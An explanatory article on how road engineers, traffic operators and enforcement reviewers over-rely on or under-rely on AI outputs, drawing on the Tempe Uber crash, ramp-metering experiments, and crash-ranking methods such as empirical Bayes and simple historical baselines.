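# Over-Reliance on AI Outputs in Road Safety and Traffic Decisions

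## How AI outputs enter road decisions, and what counts as over-reliance

Over-reliance on AI in road safety means accepting a wrong computer output when an available check, or the person's own judgement, would have shown it to be wrong. People who plan, run and police roads use outputs from crash prediction models, which estimate the number, probability or severity of crashes from road and traffic data; programs that watch traffic feeds for incidents; cameras that detect drivers holding a phone; and language models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which write text on request. In nearly all of these uses, a person still makes the final decision, at least officially. How well this prevents mistakes depends on whether the person can tell a good output from a bad one, which is difficult in road safety.

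### One road, five decisions

A road authority cannot rebuild everything, so it ranks the places in its network by risk, which engineers call network screening, and treats the worst first. The ranking usually starts from the history of fatal and serious injury crashes, but the National Academies' *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data to Enhance Safety Analysis* (2025) notes that very few individual locations have several such crashes on record. Newer models add traffic volume, speed, road layout and sometimes emergency-braking data from cars to produce a map of risky places. A safety engineer acts on the map, and then whoever holds the budget does. If the model wrongly leaves out a suburban arterial, nobody notices until years of crash records show the mistake, if they ever do.

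Once a road is on the list, somebody, often a consultant, has to pick a treatment. The engineer then needs to find a cause that a design change can remove, not just a pattern in the crashes. Kittelson, a transport engineering consultancy, gives the example of a model that identifies daylight as the cause of crashes at a junction because most of them happened during the day. The International Transport Forum's *Artificial Intelligence in Proactive Road Infrastructure Safety Management* (2021), the record of an expert roundtable at an intergovernmental body with 63 member countries, describes a mistake that is worse because it is more plausible. A model identifies congestion as the root cause of crashes and recommends widening the road, which brings more traffic and more crash risk across the whole city. An error like this also takes years to surface, and even then regression to the mean can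 hide it. A site chosen after an unusually bad spell tends to have fewer crashes afterwards whatever the authority does, so a useless treatment can look like a success.

Day-to-day traffic management decisions are much quicker. When an alert reaches a control room, the operator acts within minutes, and may lower a variable speed limit, send a patrol or watch that stretch of road more closely. Operators quickly discover a false report of a stalled car if a roadside camera covers the spot, and they learn of a crash the software missed when somebody phones it in. Predictions are harder to check. If an operator lowers the limit because the software shows a high crash risk for the next hour, and no crash follows, that outcome doesn't show whether the prediction was good.

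AI is also used to issue traffic fines. Software sorts the camera images, a person looks at the ones it flags, and a notice goes out. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports that in Queensland the software cut the number of cases needing human review by 98 percent. Reviewers therefore see about two cases in every hundred, and normally nobody sees an offence that the software misses. A wrongful fine comes to light only when a driver objects. Ta Nea's *Τα πρώτα προβλήματα με τις κλήσεις από τις «έξυπνες» κάμερες* (2026) reports 1,219 notices from eight pilot cameras in Athens, with 17 under re-examination. That 1.4 percent is not an error rate, because it leaves out wrongly fined drivers who pay without objecting.

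Enforcement errors can also last a long time. Faulty speed cameras on English motorways produced about 2,650 wrongful tickets from 2021 onwards. The cameras were automated but did not use AI. According to Head Topics' *National Highways Missed Ten Warning Signs on Faulty Speed Cameras*, the road operator received the first warnings in January 2025, and the public announcement came that December.

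The last step is the report justifying the decision, which an engineer may now draft with a chatbot and then sign. Kittelson is concerned that a user who asks for specific design guidance could get an answer assembled from non-technical descriptions. A reader who looks up the guidance can find the error in minutes. If nobody looks it up, the error stays in the file, and someone may copy it into the next project.

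### Why nobody catches the error

Serious crashes are rare, which makes forecasts of them hard to check. Suppose a junction averages one serious crash every ten years and the crashes arrive at random. The chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−0.3), or about 74 percent. For a junction twice as dangerous, it is e^(−0.6), or about 55 percent. A clean three-year record is therefore the most likely result at both junctions, so it tells an engineer very little about whether the model ranked them correctly. The rarity of fatal and serious crashes also limits how finely a model can divide up space and time, which is why the International Transport Forum counts it among the hardest technical problems in the field.

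A second difficulty is that nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. If the model predicted four crashes at a junction and one occurred after the authority rebuilt it, the treatment may have worked, or the prediction may have been too high. Good records help a little, since an analyst who knows what changed, where and when can compare treated places with similar untreated ones, but the records are often poor. Smy reports in *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit* that auditors could not determine whether the state's phone and seatbelt cameras had improved road safety. They also found inaccurate data and little evidence for how the state had chosen the camera sites.

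Sometimes someone else holds the evidence behind an AI output. The International Transport Forum describes purchases in which a government buys only "insights" and never holds the underlying data. This avoids some real privacy problems, but the authority's engineer cannot rerun the analysis. Even people who have the model may not be able to explain its output, since it is hard to trace how a neural network arrived at a given result. Yet Kittelson observes that agency staff often still have to validate the output of a vendor's product. Drivers can check even less. WhichCar's *Drivers urged to challenge AI camera fines as accuracy concerns grow* quotes a traffic lawyer, who has an obvious interest in the matter, complaining that drivers have no transparent way to verify how thoroughly humans review the images.

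Sometimes people have the means to check an AI output but not the time. The control-room operator could call a patrol, pull up a second camera and compare the sensor readings, but by then the queue may have grown and another vehicle may have run into the back of it.

These four obstacles do not all have the same remedy, because some would stop anyone from checking the output and others stop only the particular person using it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes checkability as a spectrum. At the easy end is a maze, where finding the way out is slow but anyone can follow a highlighted path and see that it works. At the hard end are outcomes that depend on chance or on things that no one recorded. A crash forecast for one junction is close to the hard end. No expert, however much time and data she has, can look at the junction and confirm that its true rate is one serious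 crash in ten years. But she can check several hundred such forecasts together and see whether the high-risk group does have more crashes.

When a reviewer lacks the time or the data to check an output, someone else could do it. One Athens driver is contesting a €350 seatbelt fine, arguing that two-thirds of the photograph is too dark to show the belt. He has only the photograph, but the traffic police can go back to the video, and police sources told Ta Nea that it is not rare for the re-check to leave the first flag unconfirmed. In the English case, drivers on the M5 got tickets for exceeding 40 mph while the overhead sign displayed 50. A reviewer could not find that fault from the speed reading alone, but could find it at once with the record of what the sign displayed.

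When the person handling an AI output lacks the records, training or time to check it, an authority can give the check to someone who has them. Training matters because the International Transport Forum thinks officials are unlikely to spot weaknesses in a risk analysis, and may not question one whose result is politically practical. When nobody can check an individual output, telling staff to be more careful doesn't help, and the authority has to test the system on many cases or give its outputs less weight.

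### The terms

Researchers usually define over-reliance more broadly than the definition at the top does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, which commonly counted any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance. The narrower definition, which requires that a check was available, suits road work better because under it, an engineer is not at fault for accepting a wrong forecast that nobody could have caught. Under-reliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting or ignoring a correct output.

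Automation bias, the tendency to use an automated output in place of searching for and weighing the evidence, can lead to over-reliance. It produces two kinds of error, a division that *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits to the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, such as confirming a phone offence when the driver was holding a wallet. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alert, such as not responding to a stalled car in a live lane. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes evidence of both from aviation and monitoring work with older, non-AI automation. Omission errors are easy to undercount because an audit of the alerts an operator accepted will not include them.

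Three further terms describe the system and the cases it examines. Suppose 10,000 drivers pass a camera and 100 of them are holding phones. The base rate, meaning how common the event is among all cases, is 1 percent. If the camera flags 150 drivers and 90 of them are holding phones, its sensitivity, the share of real events it detects, is 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 90 out of 150, or 60 percent. A vendor can truthfully advertise 90 percent sensitivity even though 40 percent of the flags a reviewer sees are wrong. Precision drops further as the event gets rarer.

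### A hundred outputs

Suppose a system produces 100 outputs and 80 of them are right. A reviewer who agrees with every one scores 80. A second reviewer checks them and does this:

| | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right outputs | 76 | 4 |
| 20 wrong outputs | 5 | 15 |

She makes 76 + 15 = 91 correct decisions. She accepts 5 of the 20 wrong outputs, an over-reliance rate of 25 percent, and rejects 4 of the 80 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of 5 percent. The reviewer who always agrees has an over-reliance rate of 100 percent and an under-reliance rate of 0 percent. Under the narrower definition, if two of the five wrong outputs she accepted were forecasts that nobody could have checked, only the other three count as over-reliance.

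The second reviewer's advantage comes from which 19 outputs she rejected. A third reviewer who rejected 19 at random would, on average, catch about 4 wrong outputs and discard about 15 right ones, for a score of roughly 69, well below the colleague who never checked anything. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formally separates how often a person sides with the system from how well they choose when to do so. It defines over-reliance as siding with the system, in cases where the two disagree, more often than a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would. Siding with it in the wrong cases is a separate failure, called discrimination loss, which can occur even when a person accepts exactly the right proportion of outputs.

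The 91 also depends on counting the rejection of a wrong output as a success. That works for a yes-or-no question such as "is this driver holding a phone?", but an engineer choosing among a dozen treatments for a junction still has to find a good one after rejecting a bad suggestion. Fok and Weld give the example of two people who can both tell perfectly when a system is right. The system is right 10 percent of the time; working alone, one person is right 80 percent of the time and the other 50. With the system, they are right 82 and 55 percent of the time, although neither over-relies on it. In the table above, the second reviewer would need to find the right answer for at least 5 of her 15 rejected outputs to beat the colleague who always agrees.

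The counts also don't show what the reviewer thought before she saw the flag. She may have accepted a wrong flag because it swayed her, or because she also mistook the wallet for a phone. Raees and Papangelis consider this the main weakness of simple rates, and 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed address it by having people answer before they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person's first answer is right, the advice is wrong, and the person switches.

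### When deferring is reasonable

If an AI tool gets 80 of 100 outputs right, an engineer who can't tell which 20 are wrong, and who would get fewer than 80 right on her own, does best to accept them all. Fok and Weld defend this kind of deference. They distinguish grading people by outcome (whether they accepted a wrong output) from grading them by strategy (whether they followed whichever party was more likely to be right), and they prefer grading by strategy. Suppose an engineer accepts identical forecasts for two identical junctions, and one junction then has a fatal crash. Under grading by outcome, the same decision is appropriate at one junction and inappropriate at the other, which can't be right as a judgement of the engineer.

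What counts as over-reliance also depends on the realistic alternative. Many local agencies lack the resources for rigorous analysis, according to the National Academies, so an agency that rejects a decent model may just go back to a raw crash count. People who try to improve on a system also often fail. Guo and colleagues cite several experiments in which a person and an AI together did worse than the AI alone.

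Still, deference of this kind can never be more accurate than the system, and it depends on somebody knowing that the figure is 80 and not 60 on these roads. It also suits some decisions better than others. Sending a patrol car to the wrong square mile for an hour does little harm, but a wrongful fine harms an individual driver, however accurate the system is on average. In *Artificial Intelligence for Understanding and Managing Transportation Behavior in Sustainable Smart Cities*, Pang, Sabir and Ashraf (2026), who work on detecting illegal driver swaps in taxis and unauthorised coach stops, would have inspectors treat such outputs as clues about where to look and leave the enforcement decision to a person who has the evidence.

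## Why operators and engineers accept wrong outputs

People who have the evidence to check an output may still not use it. Psychologists studied this problem long before current AI, and much of the present explanation goes back to a 2010 synthesis by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. It connected automation bias with complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works, and explained both largely by where people put their attention. Attention is probably not the only cause, since checking also takes effort, people can look at contrary evidence without taking it in, and some may feel that the computer shares the responsibility.

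### Attention moves elsewhere

An operator who checks every recommendation in her first month may find that 49 out of 50 are right. Her checks on those 49 changed nothing and took time she could have spent on a queue forming elsewhere, so she starts checking less. She then finds fewer errors, partly because she is checking less, and the system seems more reliable than before.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes earlier laboratory experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system while a computer diagnosed its faults. When the computer gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 percent of participants followed it in one study and 75 percent in another. Those who followed it had mostly not looked at the readings that would have exposed the error. This tendency was stronger among people who had never seen the computer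 fail during training.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows the same thing on a real road. Uber was testing a self-driving SUV, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer brake in time to avoid her. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to brake in that situation.

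The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it, and the car traveled roughly 300 feet in between. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

This was an omission error. The system did not respond to the hazard, and neither did the operator, whose job was to notice such failures. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and described her long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency".

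The operator's watching television at the wheel was misconduct, but the automation at least made it possible. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was on its second loop of the same route. She had already looked away many times without consequence. Transport Topics, a trade newspaper, reported from the board's hearing that she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. A person who had to steer could hardly have kept that up for long.

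A single crash can't show how common this behaviour is among safety drivers. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators and could have found out, but the NTSB found that it rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* summarises the board's inquiries into automated vehicles and extends the Tempe finding to safety drivers in general. They can become complacent, then distracted, and stop monitoring both the road and the system, but the summary gives no rate for how often this happens.

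### What a check costs

How soon people stop checking depends partly on how much work a check takes. In the simulation that Manzey and colleagues used, participants had to click on a tank or gauge to see its reading for ten seconds, and they needed two to four readings to confirm most diagnoses. They also had to log a carbon dioxide value every minute. An engineer may have to open dozens of crash reports to confirm a recommended treatment, with other projects waiting.

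People may also leave an error they have found because correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and some of them may have noticed the mistake and left it. In road work, an engineer who rejects a suggested treatment usually has to propose and justify another, while accepting the suggestion finishes the task. In the same experiment, people with a more favourable attitude to AI also made fewer corrections.

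*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports two studies in which people often relied on AI recommendations appropriately when a decision was easy, but became much more over-reliant when it was difficult. Someone who has no firm view of her own has little basis for questioning a recommendation. Over-reliance also grew with repeated use, even when people used the system only in short sessions over a longer period.

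*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which is mainly about language models that check code, summarises experiments on people showing that explanations beside an output can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A box drawn around a phone in a camera image probably makes checking that easy. A list of the factors behind a crash forecast mostly doesn't, because the engineer still can't see whether the forecast is right.

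### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Some people check the output and accept it even though it is wrong. Manzey and colleagues concluded from their experiments that a person may notice that the readings contradict the computer but decide to trust the computer, or may look at the readings without registering the contradiction, which they compare to "looking-but-not-seeing". A log showing that a reviewer opened an image therefore doesn't prove that she took in what was there.

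In an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, recounted by Manzey and colleagues, pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft followed a computer's wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. They did worse than they would have with no aid. The harm was greater when the computer recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was. That might be a reason to show control room operators "queue forming" rather than "lower the limit to 50". The evidence is mixed, though. When Manzey and colleagues compared three such aids in a study of 56 engineering students, complacency and automation bias appeared regardless of how much the aid did.

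*Coping with Unreliable Automation* (Morar, 2018), a University of Birmingham doctoral thesis, provides the closest evidence on road operations. Its three experiments simulate ramp metering, in which traffic lights on a slip road control how quickly vehicles join the main road. Morar modelled the experiments on a control room in Grenoble.

In the experiment relevant to looking without seeing, participants accepted or rejected a computer's suggestion to raise, lower or keep the rate at one ramp. A graph showed whether the suggestion made sense. Two other panels, a road map and a diagram of all the ramps, showed which ramp the data came from. Participants were supposed to accept only if the suggestion fitted the graph and every panel referred to the same ramp. A mismatch between panels represented a fault such as a broken sensor or delayed processing. The 32 trials included eight for each combination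 of good or bad suggestion and matching or mismatched panels, so the right answer was to accept 8 times and reject 24.

Three traffic managers from Grenoble scored 97, 100 and 97 percent. Of the 16 students Morar analysed, three did as well as the managers and 13 scored below 95 percent. The weaker students were good at rejecting suggestions that didn't fit the graph, but when the suggestion fitted the graph and the panels showed different ramps, they caught only about one case in eight.

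That figure covers only the mismatched trials in which the suggestion was otherwise right. If the suggestion was also wrong, a student could reject it for that reason and score a point without noticing the mismatch. A student who never compared the panels could therefore still get 75 percent.

Morar tracked the eye movements of seven students, five from the weaker group and two from the stronger. Both groups looked at nearly all the panels in most trials, but the weaker students spent far more of their time on the graph. Morar suggests that they expected the computer to make mistakes in choosing a rate, which looked harder, and assumed the data were correct. They may also have stopped checking once they found one thing that was right, much as radiologists sometimes stop searching an X-ray after finding the first abnormality.

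These people checked the computer's suggestion but not the data behind it. An engineer could likewise scrutinise a model's ranking of junctions without checking whether the traffic counts belong to the right roads.

There are reasons to doubt this result. Morar sorted the students into groups by their scores, so some gap between the groups was bound to appear, and seven people is very few for eye tracking. Another possible explanation is that some of the 13 forgot half the instructions. Participants had only two practice trials, and Morar excluded a seventeenth student for misunderstanding the task. The traffic managers' strong scores are encouraging, but only three managers took part, and metering ramps was not yet part of their job.

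### When the computer is usually right

The computer in that experiment was right only a quarter of the time, so the experiment was a poor test of whether good performance makes people careless. Morar's next experiment compared advice that was right 25 percent of the time with advice that was right 81 percent of the time. Morar analysed results from 19 of the 23 students who took part, excluding those who had not attempted every condition. Each student completed 128 trials, half at each level of reliability. In half of the trials, they gave their own answer before seeing the computer's, and in half they also had to enter a reason and could see the computer's reason. They received no feedback on their performance.

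In Morar's study, the median share of answers that matched the computer's was 25 percent when the computer's reliability was low and 81.25 percent when it was high. These medians equal the share of correct advice in each condition, so a student who judged every case perfectly would have produced the same figures. The figures therefore support a much weaker claim than Morar's summary that participants with the more reliable computer tended to accept its suggestions even when those suggestions were wrong.

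Students averaged 94 percent accuracy with the better computer and 90 percent with the worse one, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 19 in 100 of the better computer's suggestions were unsound, and students using it made about 6 errors per 100 trials. Morar doesn't break these errors down by type. If every error came from accepting an unsound suggestion, students accepted roughly a third of the unsound suggestions. If some errors had other causes, the over-reliance rate was lower.

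Morar cites as a sign of conformity the quarter of scores in which answers matched the computer's at least 85 percent of the time. That threshold is only four points above a perfect judge's score, and the data cleaning alone might explain the difference. Before the analysis, Morar removed each person's slowest trials, about 11 or 12 percent of the total. Those are the trials in which one would expect people to be hesitating over a contradiction. If the two slowest trials in a block of 16 both had unsound advice, even a perfect judge would match the computer in 13 of the remaining 14, or 93 percent.

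The published accounts of this experiment conflict on whether it matters who answers first. Morar and Baber (2017) wrote in the abstract of their conference paper, *Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management*, that the order affected performance. The thesis, which came out the following April, gives the statistical tests and reports no effect of order on accuracy or on agreement with the computer. The thesis is the better guide, although 19 students are too few to rule out a modest effect.

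Having to give a reason did not make the students more careful either, though it raised the median decision time from about 6 seconds to 9.5. Accuracy was unchanged with the less reliable computer and slightly lower with the more reliable one. Some students said afterwards that they had treated the form as a separate job. Because the computer's reasons appeared in the same trials, the experiment can't separate the effect of writing a reason from the effect of reading one.

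### When responsibility feels shared

At the end of each trial in the same experiment, students chose either their own answer or the computer's as the final one. In both conditions, the median student chose their own every time. Students chose the computer's answer more often when it was reliable and when the two answers tended to agree. Morar suggests that they may have wanted to shift accountability to the computer. That is possible, but the correlation with agreement was weak (about −0.2), and choosing between two identical answers doesn't change the final answer.

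*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, also suggests that people may over-rely on AI to avoid responsibility for a decision, as well as through simple error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, which is consistent with this motive but doesn't show that people defer to AI to avoid blame.

The Tempe crash is a clearer example, though it shows muddled responsibility more than blame-shifting. Uber designed its system to rely on the operator in emergencies. It deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking during testing, and had earlier stopped putting a second operator in the car. The remaining operator was the last safeguard, but she acted as though the car did not need monitoring. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight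 of its operators as a contributing factor.

### Whether an easier display makes people careless

If people skip checks that take effort, putting the evidence in one place should help, but it could also make the whole screen look more trustworthy than it is. Morar's remaining experiment compared two displays with 24 people who had never worked in traffic management. One display showed the map, ramp figures and camera views separately. The other put the ramp figures on the map and switched to the right camera automatically.

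Participants decided whether to raise, lower or keep a ramp's metering rate. The rules were to use a low rate when the main road was congested and a high rate when the queue on the ramp overflowed, and participants could consult a table of these rules throughout. Each person did 60 trials, in blocks where the computer's suggestion was right 20, 50 or 80 percent of the time.

The integrated display was faster, with a median of about 10 seconds per decision against 14, because gathering information took 2.6 seconds instead of 7.1. Median accuracy was slightly lower, at 90 percent against 95, but the difference was not statistically significant.

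Morar nevertheless suspects that the integrated display encourages complacency, because accuracy depended significantly on the computer's reliability only with that display, falling from 95 percent with the most reliable computer to 85 percent with the least reliable. This evidence is weak, because an effect that is significant on one display but not on the other doesn't establish that the displays differ, and the ten-point difference amounts to one trial in a block of ten.

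The averages across both displays limit how much participants can have over-relied on the computer. With the 80 percent computer, answers matched the suggestion in about 78 trials out of 100 and were wrong in about 8. If participants followed x of the 20 wrong suggestions, they followed 78 − x of the 80 right ones and rejected the other 2 + x. Each wrong suggestion followed and each right one rejected is an error, so x + (2 + x) can't be more than 8. That makes x at most 3, an over-reliance rate of no more than about 15 percent. The same calculation for the 20 percent computer gives between 4 and 10 of the 80 wrong suggestions, or 5 to 13 percent. These figures are approximate because Morar again left out the slowest trials, but they make it unlikely that participants often accepted wrong suggestions because the computer was usually right.

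Morar also concludes from the match rates that people can sense how reliable a computer is without feedback. The match rates alone don't show this, because somebody who ignores the suggestions and works out every trial alone will also match an 80 percent computer about 80 percent of the time. The conclusion may well be right, though, since participants decided faster with the 80 percent computer than with the 50 percent one.

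Over-reliance may still be likely in a real control room. Morar's participants had no other tasks, and everything they needed for the check was on the screen or a click away. An operator handling other incidents has far more reason to pay less attention.

### How often it happens, and to whom

Other recent experiments also find fairly low rates. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. Participants made an identification before seeing advice. The public switched from their own answer to incorrect advice in 9 percent of trials. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment measured commission errors but not omission errors.

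Professionals working on familiar tasks seem less prone to automation bias than the public. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies that tested experts on their own kind of work found much weaker evidence, or none. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no reason to review the recommendations properly, since online workers earn more by finishing quickly.

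Expertise does not fully protect people from accepting wrong outputs, as the pilots show. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured automation bias of about 7 percent among pathologists, and time pressure did not make it more frequent. Some earlier experiments found that people under time pressure relied more on automation, while others found that they relied on it less.

There seems to be no published experiment on professional road engineers reviewing crash predictions or treatment recommendations, and the closest evidence comes from Morar's three traffic managers. The survey gives some reason for concern, because most of the studies that found automation bias used forecasting tasks, which are harder, and ranking junctions by future crashes is a forecasting task. However, an engineer, unlike an online worker, has a stake in the result.

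Evidence on long-term use is just as scarce. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (2026) observes that experiments on people working with AI are often limited to single short sessions. These could easily understate complacency, which develops as people get used to a system. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and still describe research on modern AI workplaces as limited.

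### After false alarms

*Trusting the Tool* notes, citing earlier research, that false alarms are a common cause of the opposite error, ignoring correct outputs. Suppose an incident detector sends an operator to ten camera views and seven show an empty road. She learns, correctly, that most alerts are false. If she then stops checking them, she misses the three in ten that are real, and the more alerts she gets, the more tempting it is to stop.

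Manzey and colleagues followed how trust and automation bias developed over time, and found that a system failure had a stronger effect than a run of reliable performance. A system that makes one memorable mistake in its first week may take a long time to regain operators' trust. Some people also reject advice for reasons that have little to do with the system's record. Raees and Papangelis mention confidence in one's own ability to decide without help, and a fixed belief that a computer's advice is inferior.

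When the computer was right only a quarter of the time, the students in Morar's study had a median agreement with it of 25 percent, so they probably still reached the same answer as the computer in most of the trials where its advice was sound. But they had to answer every trial and could see the evidence. An operator can ignore an alert and may never learn that it was real.

An operator can over-rely and under-rely on the same system during a single shift. They may ignore an alert about one stretch of road because the last five alerts were false, and assume that another stretch is clear because the system has issued no alert for it.

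## Ranking dangerous sites with crash predictions

To rank dangerous sites, an engineer has to estimate how many crashes each one would have on average over a long period if nothing about it changed. A site's past crash count is an unreliable guide to that average, and a model's prediction can also be wrong.

### From crash records to a funded list

Ranking sites starts with three sets of data. Crash records give the place, date, type and severity of each crash, traffic counts give the average number of vehicles a day, and a road inventory lists features such as lanes, curves and lighting. An analyst divides the network into sites, usually junctions and the stretches of road between them, and assigns each crash to one. She then fits a model that relates crash counts to traffic and road features, uses it to estimate the expected crashes at each site, and ranks the sites by that estimate. Engineers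 inspect the sites at the top, and the authority funds as many treatments as it can afford. The International Transport Forum recommends that ranking tools also show the yearly social cost of the predicted crashes and the benefit-cost ratio of treating each stretch, because the site with the most crashes isn't always the one where spending would prevent the most harm.

Errors can enter the data before sites are ranked. In *Bayesian Node–Edge Modeling of Road Crashes in Central Bogotá*, Cruz Reyes and Ardila Bolívar (2026) modelled 8,169 road segments and 8,398 intersections. They had the speed limit for only 28.7 percent of the segments and filled in most of the others by road class, using 50 for arterial and collector roads and 30 for local ones. They also had no direct count of crashes at intersections, so they estimated one from the adjoining segments by adding 1 to each segment's count,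 taking logarithms, summing them and rounding. Four segments with three crashes each produce an intersection "count" of 6, although 12 crashes happened nearby and possibly none at the intersection itself. They disclose this method and recommend replacing it, but someone who sees only the finished map would read the 6 as six crashes.

### What the models output

A traditional crash prediction model, which US engineers call a safety performance function, is an equation that estimates the expected number of crashes at a site over a stated period from its traffic, length and other features. Most of these models use a negative binomial distribution for crash counts, which allows more variation than chance alone would produce. If the expected number is P, the variance is P + kP², where P is the variation due to chance and kP² reflects real differences between sites that look identical in the data,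 such as a hedge that blocks the view at one of them. The dispersion parameter k determines the size of this second term.

Machine-learning models can also output an expected crash count, but many give the probability of at least one crash in the next month, a severity category or a score for sorting sites. A score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean twice as many crashes as 0.4. An engineer can use such a score to decide which sites to inspect first, but she can't use it in a cost-benefit calculation without converting it to an expected number of crashes.

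Any model's crash prediction describes sites with the same recorded features, in the area and years its data cover, based on police crash records. It does not show what causes the crashes at a site. For example, the Bogotá model included segment length but not traffic volume. It gives segments with traffic signals a crash rate 1.9 times that of other segments, but this may only be because cities put signals on busy roads.

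### The empirical Bayes correction

The empirical Bayes method combines the model's prediction with the site's own record:

w = 1/(1 + kP)

estimate = wP + (1 − w)O

Here P is the predicted number of crashes, O is the observed number over the same period, and w is the weight on the prediction. Suppose the model predicts 2 crashes at a junction in five years, the police recorded 8, and k is 0.5. Then w = 1/(1 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.5, and the estimate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.

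The junction is probably worse than others of its kind, but not as bad as its record suggests. Three of the eight crashes are best attributed to chance, so the authority should not credit a later treatment with removing them. If it rebuilds the junction and 4 crashes follow in the next five years, a simple before-and-after comparison shows a 50 percent reduction. Compared with the 5 crashes expected without treatment, the reduction is 20 percent, or a crash modification factor (expected crashes with the treatment divided by expected crashes without it) of 0.8. Even that reduction could be due to chance, since a junction that truly averages 5 crashes has 4 or fewer in about 44 percent of five-year periods.

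The prediction's weight, w, is the share of the variance that comes from chance, P/(P + kP²). In the example, chance contributes 2 and real differences between sites contribute 0.5 × 2² = 2, so the prediction and the record count equally. At a much busier site with a prediction of 20, w falls to 0.09, and the estimate depends mostly on the record.

The result can depend heavily on k. Cruz Reyes and Ardila Bolívar estimated k at 0.45 for intersections and 2.77 for segments. With the same P of 2 and O of 8, those values give estimates of 4.8 and 7.1. Their 95 percent interval for the segment k runs from 0.67 to 2.87, which would put the estimate between 5.4 and 7.1.

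Some publications report the inverse of the dispersion parameter k. *Assessing the Influence of Pavement Performance on Road Safety* (2025) uses θ, which equals 1/k. An engineer who takes θ = 2 from such a model and enters it as k gets an estimate of 6.8 instead of 5. She then attributes one crash to a bad spell when she should attribute three. She can catch the error by checking whether the documentation gives the variance as P + kP² or P + P²/θ.

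### When a high count means a busy road

A raw crash count depends on how dangerous a road is, how much traffic it carries and how long it is. Ranking by count favours busy sites, as the National Academies point out, and *Enhancing Crash Frequency Modeling Based on Augmented Multi-Type Data* (2025) notes that longer segments have more crashes because they cover more road. Dividing the count by traffic volume gives a crash rate, but this fully corrects for traffic only if crashes rise in proportion to it, and on many roads they don't.

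If the top of a list consists mostly of the longest and busiest segments, the engineer should compare each site's crash count with the prediction for its type. An arterial with 12 crashes and a prediction of 12 is ordinary for its size, while a short local street with 5 crashes and a prediction of 1 probably has something wrong with it. The arterial may still rank first, because a treatment that removes a fifth of crashes at either site would prevent more crashes on the arterial.

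### Whether a complex model beats a simple count

Patel's *Replication Failure and Trivial Baselines in Road-Level Crash Prediction* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence against assuming that a complex model ranks sites better. Patel tested two graph neural networks, which use information about each road segment and its neighbours, in the London boroughs of Westminster, Tower Hamlets and Lambeth. One was Patel's own design and the other was a reconstruction of a published model. In 18 tests, each model learned from past data and then predicted crashes over the following two weeks. Patel measured the share of each day's crashes that fell on the 20 percent of segments with the highest predicted risk. Random ranking would score about 20 percent.

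| Ranking method | Share of crashes on the top 20% of segments |
|---|---|
| Past crash count, about 8 years | 83.9% |
| Empirical Bayes | 83.8% |
| Past crash count, 5 years | 81.0% |
| Patel's network | 80.1% |
| Reconstructed published network | 66.6% |

Ranking segments by their number of past crashes over about eight years, which requires no model, did better than both networks. With five years of crashes, the difference between this count and Patel's network was not statistically significant.

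The published model had scored 72.6 percent, against 45.0 percent for a historical average, but that average used only one year of data. Patel varied the number of past days and years in the simple count and got scores from 22.7 to 83.9 percent. A vendor's claim to beat "historical data" therefore means little unless the vendor says how many years of data the comparison used. The International Transport Forum recommended in 2021 that benchmarks always check whether a model beats a simple extrapolation from observed crashes.

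This is a single-author preprint whose main result comes from one city, though Patel found a similar pattern in Delaware. There, one month of crashes already captured 87.8 percent on the busiest fifth of the ranking, so a longer history added only 5.3 points. On the top 5 percent of segments, which is closer to what an authority could inspect, a longer history raised the score from 46.2 to 64.6 percent.

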